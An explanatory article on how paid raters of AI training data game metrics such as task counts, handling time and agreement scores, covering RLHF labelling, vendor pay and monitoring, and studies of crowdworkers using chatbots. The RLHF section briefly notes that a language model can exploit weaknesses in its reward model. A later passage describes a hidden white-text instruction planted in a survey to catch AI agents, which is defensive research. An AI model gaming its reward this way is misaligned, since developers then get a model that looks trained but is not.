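# How paid raters and annotators game the metrics that govern AI training data

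## What do paid raters contribute to AI training, and what counts as gaming?

Raters, also called annotators, are people whom companies pay to label, compare, write or grade the material used to train and test AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of factual knowledge, but it doesn't yet reliably answer the question someone has asked. Developers train it to do that in later stages, together called post-training, which rely heavily on people's judgements. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data for its Claude 4 models.

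Paid raters are themselves measured on metrics such as tasks finished, minutes per task and agreement with other raters. Gaming means improving these numbers without judging any better, and sometimes by judging worse. The easiest way to see where gaming enters the system is to follow a single judgement through it.

### One comparison, from the rater's screen to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4, whose answer was rated higher, replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source.

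The winning answer deserved to win, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But it was also much longer, more polite and more cautious, and the preference label, which is the record used in training, shows only that it won. A rater who clicked on the longer answer without reading either one would have produced the same label.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes a common five-point rating scale that runs from "A much better than B", through a tie, to "B much better than A". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Each rating was then reduced to A or B for training, so the data no longer showed a rater's hesitation. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the other one. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for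 the news site 404 Media, reports that raters on one OpenAI project read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses.

Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

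P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The South African label, for instance, raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. One label changes the scores very little, but from many thousands the reward model learns which features the winning answers tend to share, and it can then score answers that no rater has seen.

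In the last stage, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because the language model can otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but uses the same formula.

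That formula carries a definite picture of the people behind the labels. All of them judge by the same hidden scores. They slip, but only in one manner: often when two answers are about equally good, rarely when one is far better, and never with a lean towards anything except quality. Whether the rater was expert, tired, hurried or paid by the piece does not enter. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring the differences can bias the scores. A common repair gives each rater a reliability number, β:

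P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

A rater with a large β nearly always picks the better answer. A rater with a β of zero clicks at random, choosing each answer with probability one half whatever the answers are, and a rater with a negative β tends to pick the worse one. No single β describes a rater who always picks the longer answer, because those choices depend on length, which only sometimes coincides with quality.

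### What else raters make, and who stands between them and the developer

Besides comparing answers, raters write example answers for a model to imitate, though language models have taken over much of this work. Lambert judges that within a year or two models became far better than people at generating answers. In Lambert's view, the main other use of human data today is in writing prompts, which determine what topics a model trains on, and in challenging tasks at the edge of what models can do. Raters also do safety work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in an extract that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly.

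Rubrics have become more important because few kinds of work can be tested automatically. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers therefore pay professionals to list the criteria for good work, and a person or an AI judge can then grade new answers against the list. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a writer it calls Katya, who took up this work after AI had automated much of her field, content marketing. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then a detailed checklist of what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours. Other workers reviewed the finished work, and the managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

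Katya's employer, Mercor, is a vendor that recruits raters and sells their work to AI developers. It began in 2023 as a recruiting platform, switched to training data after developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce it, and now reports that about 30,000 of them work for it each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. The developer and vendor typically agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers the data in batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, the vendor delivers preference data weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are mostly spent on calibration, and developers expect to discard a larger share of those early batches.

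Within the vendor's workforce, reviewers check and score other raters' submissions. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Reviewers on these projects look for signs that a chatbot did the work, among other things, and are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not use AI detection tools, or AI of any kind, for this check.

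A developer at the top of this chain sees the labels but usually knows little about how raters arrived at them. The vendor can see more of the work. Katya, for example, had to install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. Such software can record how long a screen was active but not whether the rater weighed the two answers on it, so the companies up the chain manage raters by what they can count.

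### Where gaming begins

Gaming means raising a measured score in ways that don't improve the work being measured, or that harm it. For example, a rater with an hourly target for comparisons might click on the longer answer each time without reading. Her hourly count would rise, and on the South African question she would even have been right. But the developer is paying for her judgement, and choosing by length gives it nothing useful, since a program could count the words for free.

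Gaming a metric may or may not break a rule. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models to complete projects, so a rater who uses one to finish sooner is both gaming the metric and breaching her contract. A rater who marks whatever she expects her colleagues to mark is also gaming the metric, but she may not be breaking any rule. An experienced rater who works fast because she knows the subject is not gaming, although on a dashboard of minutes per task she may look just like a rater who never reads the tasks.

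How much intent gaming requires is harder to settle. Crowdsourcing researchers have long studied a related type of worker, the "spammer", and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) finds that definitions of the term differ on intent. Some writers reserve it for people who deliberately rush through tasks to earn more. Others apply it to anyone who labels at random, whether from ignoring the criteria, skipping the text or running a script. The important point for gaming is that the score no longer reflects the work because of how the rater chose to work. She may have chosen to work that way out of greed, or just as easily because she thought her target was unreasonable.

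### Bad labels with other causes

A rater makes an honest error when she reads both answers, tries to judge them correctly, and gets it wrong, perhaps because she believes Zuma is still in office. Clearer instructions or better-informed raters reduce such errors, and if the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out as more people label the same item. But honest errors may not always be independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions affect a rater's state and so shift her labels in a consistent direction.

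Careful raters can also disagree without either being mistaken. If both models had named the right president, one rater could have preferred the bare name and another the caveat. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates such disagreements from errors. The researchers treat labels that logically contradict each other as errors and filter them out. When two annotators agree that one answer is better but differ on whether the other is "normal" or "bad", the researchers keep both labels and model the spread. Lambert leaves open whether professional raters follow the client's instructions about what to prefer or their own values.

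Raters sometimes have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. A rater asked to score a chatbot's routine greeting, for example, has to enter something. In other cases, she forms a view on the spot that would have been different if the question had been worded differently. Two raters can also each be consistent but measure different things, because one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency skewed ratings in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters were not necessarily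 cheating, since a sincere person with no settled view can be as inconsistent between sessions as someone who isn't reading. If the problem is the question's wording, the remedy is to reword it.

Steering is mislabelling in order to influence the model. Suppose a rater wants chatbots to hedge more, and actually prefers the hedged answer about six times in ten. If she picks it every time, she pulls the fitted scores further toward hedging than truthful labels would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training procedure as strategyproof if no labeller, whatever the others submit, can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Standard RLHF does not meet this definition. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), this is because labellers can exaggerate how consistently they prefer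 an answer. If they can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how consistently they prefer it, RLHF converges on a strategyproof voting rule.

The voting comparison has a formal basis. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that a Bradley–Terry fit over raters with differing views amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that scores each option by its average rank on the ballots. Raters who understand the rule can influence the result through their labels. These proofs concern incentives and don't establish whether any paid rater has acted on them. A rater who steers the model this way cares about its behaviour and would continue even on a flat wage, so the developer has to defend against it through how it combines the labels.

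Sabotage aims to make the training fail. In September 2026 a contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about deliberately sabotaging the models. The contractor said the method was sometimes to "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" and at other times to pick the worst output. The contractor had felt guilty about the work at first, and was unsure how much difference the bad ratings made because hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous person's account of their own conduct, so it can't be used to estimate how common sabotage is.

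Clicking at random and deliberately picking the worse answer would look quite different in the data. On easy comparisons with a known answer, random clicking gets about half of them right, while deliberately picking the worse answer gets nearly all of them wrong. Carelessness alone would hardly ever produce the second result, because the rater has to recognise the better answer to avoid it. Random clicks meant to harm the model differ only in motive from those of a rater in a hurry. A bonus for accuracy might get the hurried rater to start reading the answers again, but it is less likely to influence someone who wants the model to get worse.

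Fleisig and colleagues measured part of the harm done by confusing these cases. They used two datasets in which the spammers were already marked. In DICES-350, 123 raters each judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them failed the quality checks. The other dataset was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 40 of them failed. The researchers tested three common filters that rank raters by their labels alone and remove the lowest-ranked. On the survey, no filter ever classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, two of the three helped a little, and they worked best when they removed only the bottom 2% to 4%.

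These filters penalize raters for answering unusually. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest raters, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A rater who always clicks the most common answer often agrees with the majority and can pass, while an attentive rater with a minority view may be removed. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label from those who remained drifted away from the average among honest raters.

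## How are raters paid and scored, and what does that reward?

Vendors decide what a rater earns and whether to keep her based on numbers such as tasks finished, minutes logged and mistakes found by a checker. Pay schemes differ mainly in who bears the cost when careful work takes longer than planned, which affects which shortcuts are worth taking.

### Pay schemes

The simplest arrangement is a fixed price per task, as on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A rater who takes twice as long over each task to be careful earns half as much per hour. Some developers buy from vendors on similar terms. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an ethnography of two annotation centres in India, describes clients that paid for a fixed volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and others that contracted a fixed number of people full time. A vendor that sells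 by volume has a reason to want fast raters even if it pays them by the shift.

Mercor pays some raters a flat fee for a whole set of tasks. *Contracts*, a help page for the vendor's workers, calls this a deliverable-based contract and says it is typical of rubric projects. Mercor doesn't track the rater's time, usually expects the work within seven days, and pays nothing until it has approved every item. If the customer changes its plans, the contract may end without notice. Raters therefore get paid soonest by doing whatever satisfies the person approving the work.

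Most Mercor contracts pay by the hour instead, up to a weekly cap. A worker can hold several contracts at once but can't work more than 80 hours a week in total. Mercor pays "irrespective of the quality of work", although a rater who does poor work can lose future projects. Raters no longer earn less for working carefully or more for working fast, but they now have an incentive to take longer than necessary or leave the timer running when they aren't working.

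Mercor therefore deducts time that it judges unproductive. According to Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, a monitoring program called Insightful may take a few screenshots an hour, and a person reviews suspicious logs before removing any hours. Grounds for removal include idling, unrelated activity, junk submissions and breaking the rules on AI. The rater gets an email explaining the deduction and can dispute it. But a rater who loses hours "should not anticipate ongoing participation" in the project, so she can lose far more pay than the deducted hours were worth.

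Some schemes pay by the hour only up to a limit. In a lawsuit covered by Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), former worker Steve McKinney alleges that Scale AI's Outlier division advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or deny pay when work ran past a time limit. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a warning in a British Outlier advertisement that "lower rates may apply" during onboarding and "project overtime phases". Past such a limit, hourly pay works much like a flat fee, because taking more time over a task earns the rater little or nothing.

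Unpaid time also makes the advertised rate a poor guide to what raters earn. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that, counting time spent on meetings, training and administration, they made about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. Each figure is one worker's estimate, but a rater is likely to consider this effective hourly pay when she decides how long to spend on a task.

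### Performance scores

Pay is only part of the incentive, since scores influence who gets more work. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues give the fullest description of how a vendor builds these scores. In 2022, one of them spent 160 hours watching annotators at two centres affiliated with a company the researchers call Data Futures. The annotators matched products for price comparisons, labelled maps and checked bills for shops without tills. None of the projects described involved comparing chatbot answers, but the same measures would suit almost any labelling work.

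Every hour, annotators entered in a shared spreadsheet how many tasks they had finished. One team leader told them they could leave for lunch only if they had done 25 an hour. In the shop project, where tasks arrived irregularly, staff calculated each annotator's average handling time in minutes per task. They coloured the result green if it met a baseline the client had accepted and red if it didn't.

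The centres also logged an error against an annotator whenever a checker changed her verdict, so their "accuracy" measured agreement with a checker, who could be wrong. A vendor can also score agreement more directly, by giving the same item to several raters and counting how often each one matches the rest.

Managers combined these records into a performance score from 1 to 4, with components for productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". They scored goodwill by asking whether the annotator followed instructions, took on tasks without prompting, supported teammates, adapted to changing demands and often requested time off. An annotator who helped her teammates but needed a lot of leave could get the same score as an unhelpful one who was never absent.

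Teams negotiated the targets behind the productivity component with clients. A team would try a new dataset for an hour or so, work out the average pace and propose it to the client. For one mapping project, the team arrived at 50 tasks an hour, and the client pushed for 60 to 70. Clients also used a team's past speed to argue for a higher target, which gave annotators a reason not to work too fast. Managers at the company knew well that people who could do 50 tasks in the trial hour, when they were fresh, couldn't necessarily keep up that pace all day for weeks.

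Supervisors could see that this pressure led to errors. A junior team leader on the product-matching project, where the daily target was 250, said that someone who had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning would make more errors in the afternoon while catching up. The hourly tracker helped the leader see where errors were likely to come from, but it was also part of the reason the annotator was hurrying.

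More recent projects add grades from reviewers. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), a Wired essay by a television writer who took on 20 AI training contracts in eight months, describes a video-captioning project on which reviewers graded each annotator's work from 1 to 5. Managers at first kept the grades private, then revealed them to encourage competition. Most annotators seemed to be getting about 2, and managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored lower. They also promised a "golden batch" of tasks to annotators who consistently scored 5 and finished tasks in well under the recommended time.

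The reviewers' corrections included changing "red" to "maroon" and "grunt" to "grunting". Fowler writes that scores went down no matter how hard people worked. If that is right, the grades gave annotators little reason to take more care, but they could still control their handling time.

In the blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes working for an unnamed AI training platform whose software treated mouse movement as work. Workers whose activity fell below 65% risked having their access to tasks restricted, even though the job often involved reading long passages and watching videos closely. Salomons slid the mouse around the desk while reading, which did no harm to the data. But he also stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or video, because they would lower his score however well he did them. If others did the same, the score would have steered workers away from the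 tasks that needed the most attention.

### Target times and monitoring at Mercor

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), the original version of the Verge and New York Magazine report that follows Katya, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. One of them, Chris, turned to Mercor after losing work in television. Software called Insightful tracked his time to the second and, if he went a few minutes without typing, prompted him to say whether he had been working. Chris said colleagues would sometimes post that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task and hoped this was all right, and would be gone by the next day.

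Chris began switching Insightful off while he read instructions. When he reached the target time on a task, he stopped the clock and finished the work unpaid. He was gaming his handling time, since his recorded speed improved although the work took just as long. The developer may still have received good data, but the vendor's records falsely showed a difficult task fitting comfortably within the target time.

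Such inaccurate records could make later targets harder to meet, although no one has shown that they did at Mercor. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands rose while pay and time limits fell. He attributes much of this to how developers buy data. A developer pauses a project to see how the first batch affects its model, then returns with different instructions. If the new instructions make the tasks slower, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, so the vendor either cuts pay or tells people to work faster. One retail expert whose target fell from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half, turned off the tracker and asked chatbots for help.

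Vendors told Dzieza that they need monitoring to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, since vendors sell verified human expertise. Mercor tells its workers that monitoring keeps the platform fair to those who produce good work. It checks for idle timers, long stretches of "low or simulated activity" and tampering with Insightful, and penalties range from reduced pay to suspension. Under its published policy, which is milder than Chris's account suggests, Mercor pays for legitimate hours by default even when the output is poor, and a person decides every deduction.

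Both accounts may be accurate. The policy covers whether Mercor will pay for an extra hour, while Chris feared losing his place on the project if he recorded one. A Mercor spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected something closer to a full-time job. Dzieza's interviews show how targets can affect people, but not how many of Mercor's workers do what Chris did.

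### When a shortcut pays

A simple model shows how the pay and the threat of removal work against each other. Suppose a rater can take a shortcut for an hour. Let g be the extra money she makes in that hour, p the chance that the vendor catches and removes her, and L the amount she loses if it does. If money is all she cares about, the shortcut pays when

g > p × L

If a vendor pays $1 a task, a rater who spends six minutes on each comparison finishes ten an hour and earns $10. If she skims each one in 90 seconds, she finishes 40 and earns $40. Her gain from skimming, g, is $30 an hour.

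Whether skimming tempts her depends on what she would lose if she were removed. If she expects another 100 hours of careful work at $10 an hour and has no other job to go to, that loss, L, is $1,000. Skimming then pays only if her chance of removal is below 3% an hour. She would skim 40 tasks an hour, so the vendor could deter her by catching about one skimmed task in 1,300. Even fairly light checking can deter someone who values the job and expects it to last.

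The same checks deter her much less when the work is about to end. With ten hours left, removal would cost her only $100, so the vendor would need a 30% chance of catching her each hour. With three hours left, even certain removal would cost her $30, no more than she gained by skimming. Having another job available at $8 an hour would also reduce her loss. With 100 hours left, she would lose only the $2 difference in hourly pay, or $200 instead of $1,000, and skimming would pay whenever the hourly risk of being caught was below 15%.

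Raters often have little idea how long a project will last. Fowler joined one that was supposed to offer 20 hours a week for two months, but she worked ten hours a week for two weeks before it closed without notice. A vendor that starts and stops work this way weakens its threat of removal, because a rater has little reason to protect a job she expects to lose anyway. The vendor can restore some of that threat by withholding pay for work already done, which adds to L whether or not the project continues.

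Which shortcuts are profitable depends on how raters are paid. A rater paid $50 an hour earns nothing extra by skimming, but earns $25 by leaving the desk for half an hour with the timer running. Monitoring software makes this riskier. If the vendor then adds a target time to keep hourly workers from dawdling, they again have a reason to hurry, this time to protect their jobs.

### Why measured work crowds out the rest

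A rater can also respond to a score without breaking any rule, by putting her effort where it counts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their worker divides her effort between several activities, only some of which her employer can measure well. For a rater, the measured activity might be finishing tasks, and the unmeasured one thinking hard about the ambiguous cases. A basic version looks like this:

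pay = w + b × t₁

cost to the worker = C(t₁ + t₂)

Here w is a fixed wage, t₁ is effort on the measured activity, t₂ is effort on the unmeasured one, and b is the reward for each unit of t₁. C, the strain of working, depends only on total effort, so an hour of thinking is as tiring as an hour of finishing tasks.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because up to a point they would rather be occupied than idle. When b is zero, the worker gains nothing by favouring either activity, so she may as well divide her time as the employer asks. If b is even slightly above zero, each minute she moves from t₂ to t₁ earns her more money and takes no extra effort. In this version of the model, she keeps moving time until she spends none on the unmeasured activity.

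Real workers are less extreme, but a bonus for one activity still draws effort away from another that competes for the same time. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who needs both may do better with a flat wage than with any bonus for the one it can measure. They applied the argument to schools, where paying teachers for pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The argument is weaker when the activities help each other. If reading closely made a rater faster, a bonus for speed would encourage close reading as well.

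Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed an annotator, Teju, who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Neither could the coworkers she asked. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" The software let annotators skip items without risking an error. But the client needed people on this project because its software couldn't match such products with confidence. If annotators skip the doubtful cases, their accuracy rises while the dataset loses some of the labels the client needs most.

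One possible answer is to measure more of the job, provided the new measure captures what the old one missed. For instance, vendors can plant tasks with known answers among the ordinary ones. The goodwill score at the Indian centres was also meant to credit things that counts of tasks and errors left out, but it combined helpfulness with obedience and attendance in a single number. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests another option, which is to weaken the rewards for the rest of the work when an important part is hard to measure.

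### Careful raters and frightened ones

The shortcut model predicts too much cheating if it assumes raters care only about money. At one of the Indian centres, three or four annotators worked together to check the bill of an adult who had taken three children shopping. Each annotator followed one child on video and noted what went into the cart and stayed there, and then they agreed on the final contents. The centre's system could credit the task to only one of them, so the others gave up time they could have spent on their own counts.

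More than four in five raters passed the quality checks in each of Fleisig and colleagues' two datasets. Passing a check doesn't prove that someone worked carefully throughout, and some skimmers surely got through. But these figures would be hard to explain if every rater skimmed whenever skimming earned them more.

Fear of losing the work complicates the model in another way. So far only the skimmer has risked removal, but on Chris's project the people who disappeared had admitted to taking too long. Let p_s be the chance of removal for a rater who takes the shortcut, and p_c the chance for one who works carefully and misses the target. The shortcut now pays when

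g > (p_s − p_c) × L

Suppose an hourly-paid rater would lose $5,000 if she were removed, and her chance of removal is 2% if she skims and 5% if she works carefully but exceeds the time targets. Skimming earns her nothing extra, but it reduces her expected loss from $250 to $100. The more she needs the job, the stronger her reason to skim. If the vendor had better checks and looser targets, so that skimming carried the 5% risk and careful work the 2% risk, her need for the job would instead give her a reason to work carefully.

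Insecurity can therefore produce either behaviour, depending on what gets people removed. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother who worked for Mercor, told Dzieza that she raced to keep up as requirements grew and the expected time shrank. Fowler was also short of money, but on her captioning project the tasks kept running out. She scrolled through thousands of videos to find the ones other annotators avoided, with distorted sound and regional accents that she thought only a fellow Celt could follow. She kept herself employed by taking the hardest work and spacing out her submissions to last through the periods without new tasks.

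## How often do raters hand their work to a chatbot?

One of Mercor's retail experts began asking chatbots for help as the time allowed for each task shrank. Nobody has published how many raters on AI training projects do the same. Researchers have instead measured chatbot use on public crowdwork sites, where anyone can post a small paid task and record how people complete it.

### The first estimate

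The earliest figure dates from around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They expected each summary to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for a person but easy for a chatbot.

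The researchers trained a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a given text. The human examples were 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. The machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. On summaries held back from training, the classifier was right 99% of the time. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries of this kind.

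The 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries. The classifier rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely machine-written than not, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely to be machine-written. The researchers' published range of 33–46% reflects the choice of cut-off and leaves out chance variation in which workers took the task. With that variation included, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 45% at the strict cut-off and from 31% to 61% at the loose one.

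The task page also recorded every keystroke, copy and paste, and the researchers used these records to check the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries straight into the box, and the classifier rated all five as human. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still pass all five about one time in twenty.

Workers had pasted text into the other 41 summaries. Many had copied chunks of the abstract and trimmed them, so pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared very little wording with the abstract, so the text had come either from a chatbot or from a worker writing in another window. The classifier attributed ten of those 13 to ChatGPT.

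A sample of 44 people shows that chatbot use was common on this task, but not whether the rate was closer to a fifth or three-fifths. The task was also chosen because chatbots do it easily, so the result is a poor guide to the rest of crowdwork.

### About a third on Prolific

A month later the researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a site where academics recruit paid participants. They reported the results in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Two of the paper's six authors were Prolific employees. The version in *Communications of the ACM* (2025) covers 161 workers. Three ways of turning the classifier's probabilities into an overall rate of chatbot use gave 33%, 35% and 35%, with a margin of five to eight points either way. The classifier had no information about pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the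 summaries that contained pasted text and 9% of the rest.

These workers had received no instructions about chatbots, so the third who used one were not necessarily cheating. The researchers warn against equating chatbot use with cheating.

A second round, on 23 July 2023, split 720 workers into nine groups, mainly to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. One group of about 80 did the task with no restrictions. The classifier estimated that 28% of that group used a chatbot, while 16% admitted it and a stricter test found 11%. The stricter test counted only workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Across all nine groups, only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by the stricter test admitted using a chatbot, which suggests that workers underreport their use.

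### Good summaries that resemble one another

The summaries the classifier flagged as chatbot-written scored better on the researchers' measure of quality. They kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the rest, and earlier research had found that this measure closely matched people's judgements of quality. The flagged summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a scale of how far texts resemble one another, compared with 27.1% for the others. The method probably accounts for some of that gap, because a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that share it.

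A reviewer who grades one summary at a time would have good reason to prefer the chatbot's. The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares the whole batch. Suppose a developer commissions one example answer from each of a thousand people to capture many ways of explaining something. If a third of them ask the same chatbot, each answer may earn a high grade even though the collection has much less variety than the developer paid for. The developer could have got the chatbot's answers directly, probably for less money.

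Workers have a financial reason to use a chatbot anyway. Those who admitted using one finished in 22% less time than those who didn't. At a fixed price per task, that raises hourly earnings by 28%.

### What workers admit and what researchers notice

Surveys give similar numbers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used chatbots for open-ended questions. That figure counts people who have used one, however often, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of summaries a chatbot wrote. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review in a psychology journal, also puts reported use at nearly a third for crowdwork that involves a lot of writing, but it draws on existing studies and so isn't independent confirmation.

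Xu, a researcher on the self-report study, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that many participants turned to AI when they found the instructions unclear. Some felt confused, frustrated or overloaded and stopped paying full attention. If raters react the same way, those on AI training projects should be especially likely to use AI, because their instructions are long and often change partway through.

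Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers to write free text. Much of that work resembled what raters do for AI developers. Fifty-eight of the 100 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs, and 38 had used them to produce training data. Forty-four of the 100 had seen chatbot-written answers in their data.

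That 44% is a share of researchers, so one who found a single chatbot answer in a thousand counts the same as one who found five hundred. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or had learned what to look for.

Most of these sightings also rested on judgement rather than proof. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had relied on a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and 28 on suspiciously fast completion, which could also come from a rater rushing. Nine had firmer evidence because workers had told them they used AI. Nine of the survey's own 155 respondents also said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions hadn't prohibited.

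### Software that answers the whole survey

All of these figures concern people who get help from a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) calls this partial mediation. The person stays at the keyboard and uses the chatbot for some of the work, such as translating a question or drafting a reply. A participant can also hand the entire job to an AI agent, a program that opens the web page, reads the questions, clicks the buttons and writes the answers. The paper calls this full delegation and treats the two as ends of a continuum.

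In a pilot study that Rilla and colleagues ran on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Rilla and colleagues present the pilot as an illustration of the problem, not as a new empirical finding. The 45% includes everyone who copied or pasted anything, so it is hard to tell how many used a chatbot. The Mechanical Turk workers who trimmed chunks of the abstract had also pasted text without necessarily using one.

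For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and hid an instruction in white text on a white background, which software would read but a person wouldn't see. Sixteen participants (1.6%) included the hidden keyword, "hazelnut", in their answers. A commercial bot detector had given low scores to only two of them. A person who copied the whole page into a chatbot could also have picked up the hidden text, so the trap doesn't cleanly separate delegation from mediation.

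In April 2026 a preprint funded by Prolific reported that full delegation was rare. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk. The second version of the preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), describes the same 5,200 respondents as 13 samples from ten platforms and gives a rate of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

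This result is compatible with the estimates of a third because the two measure different things. Prolific's main test automatically checks the software environment in which someone takes the survey. A person who reads a question, asks ChatGPT and pastes in the reply can pass because she is still operating her own browser. The preprint also reports that people used chatbots for help with open-ended or difficult questions, at levels consistent with earlier research. A survey platform can therefore have almost no AI agents and still collect a good deal of chatbot-written text.

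Even the Mechanical Turk figure may have little to do with modern AI. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the work and co-authored the 2023 study, told Retraction Watch that the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When three AI chatbots took the survey as a test by the team, the chatbots beat people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flagged responses probably came from simple scripted bots of the kind that have troubled online surveys for decades.

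Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who showed in 2025 that AI could infiltrate online surveys, is unconvinced by the Prolific study, which he declined an invitation to work on. He objects that the company has a financial stake in the result, and that nobody can verify its claims because it hasn't let outside researchers use its detection tool. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The rest are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the findings in an open letter questioning whether the problem is as widespread as people think.

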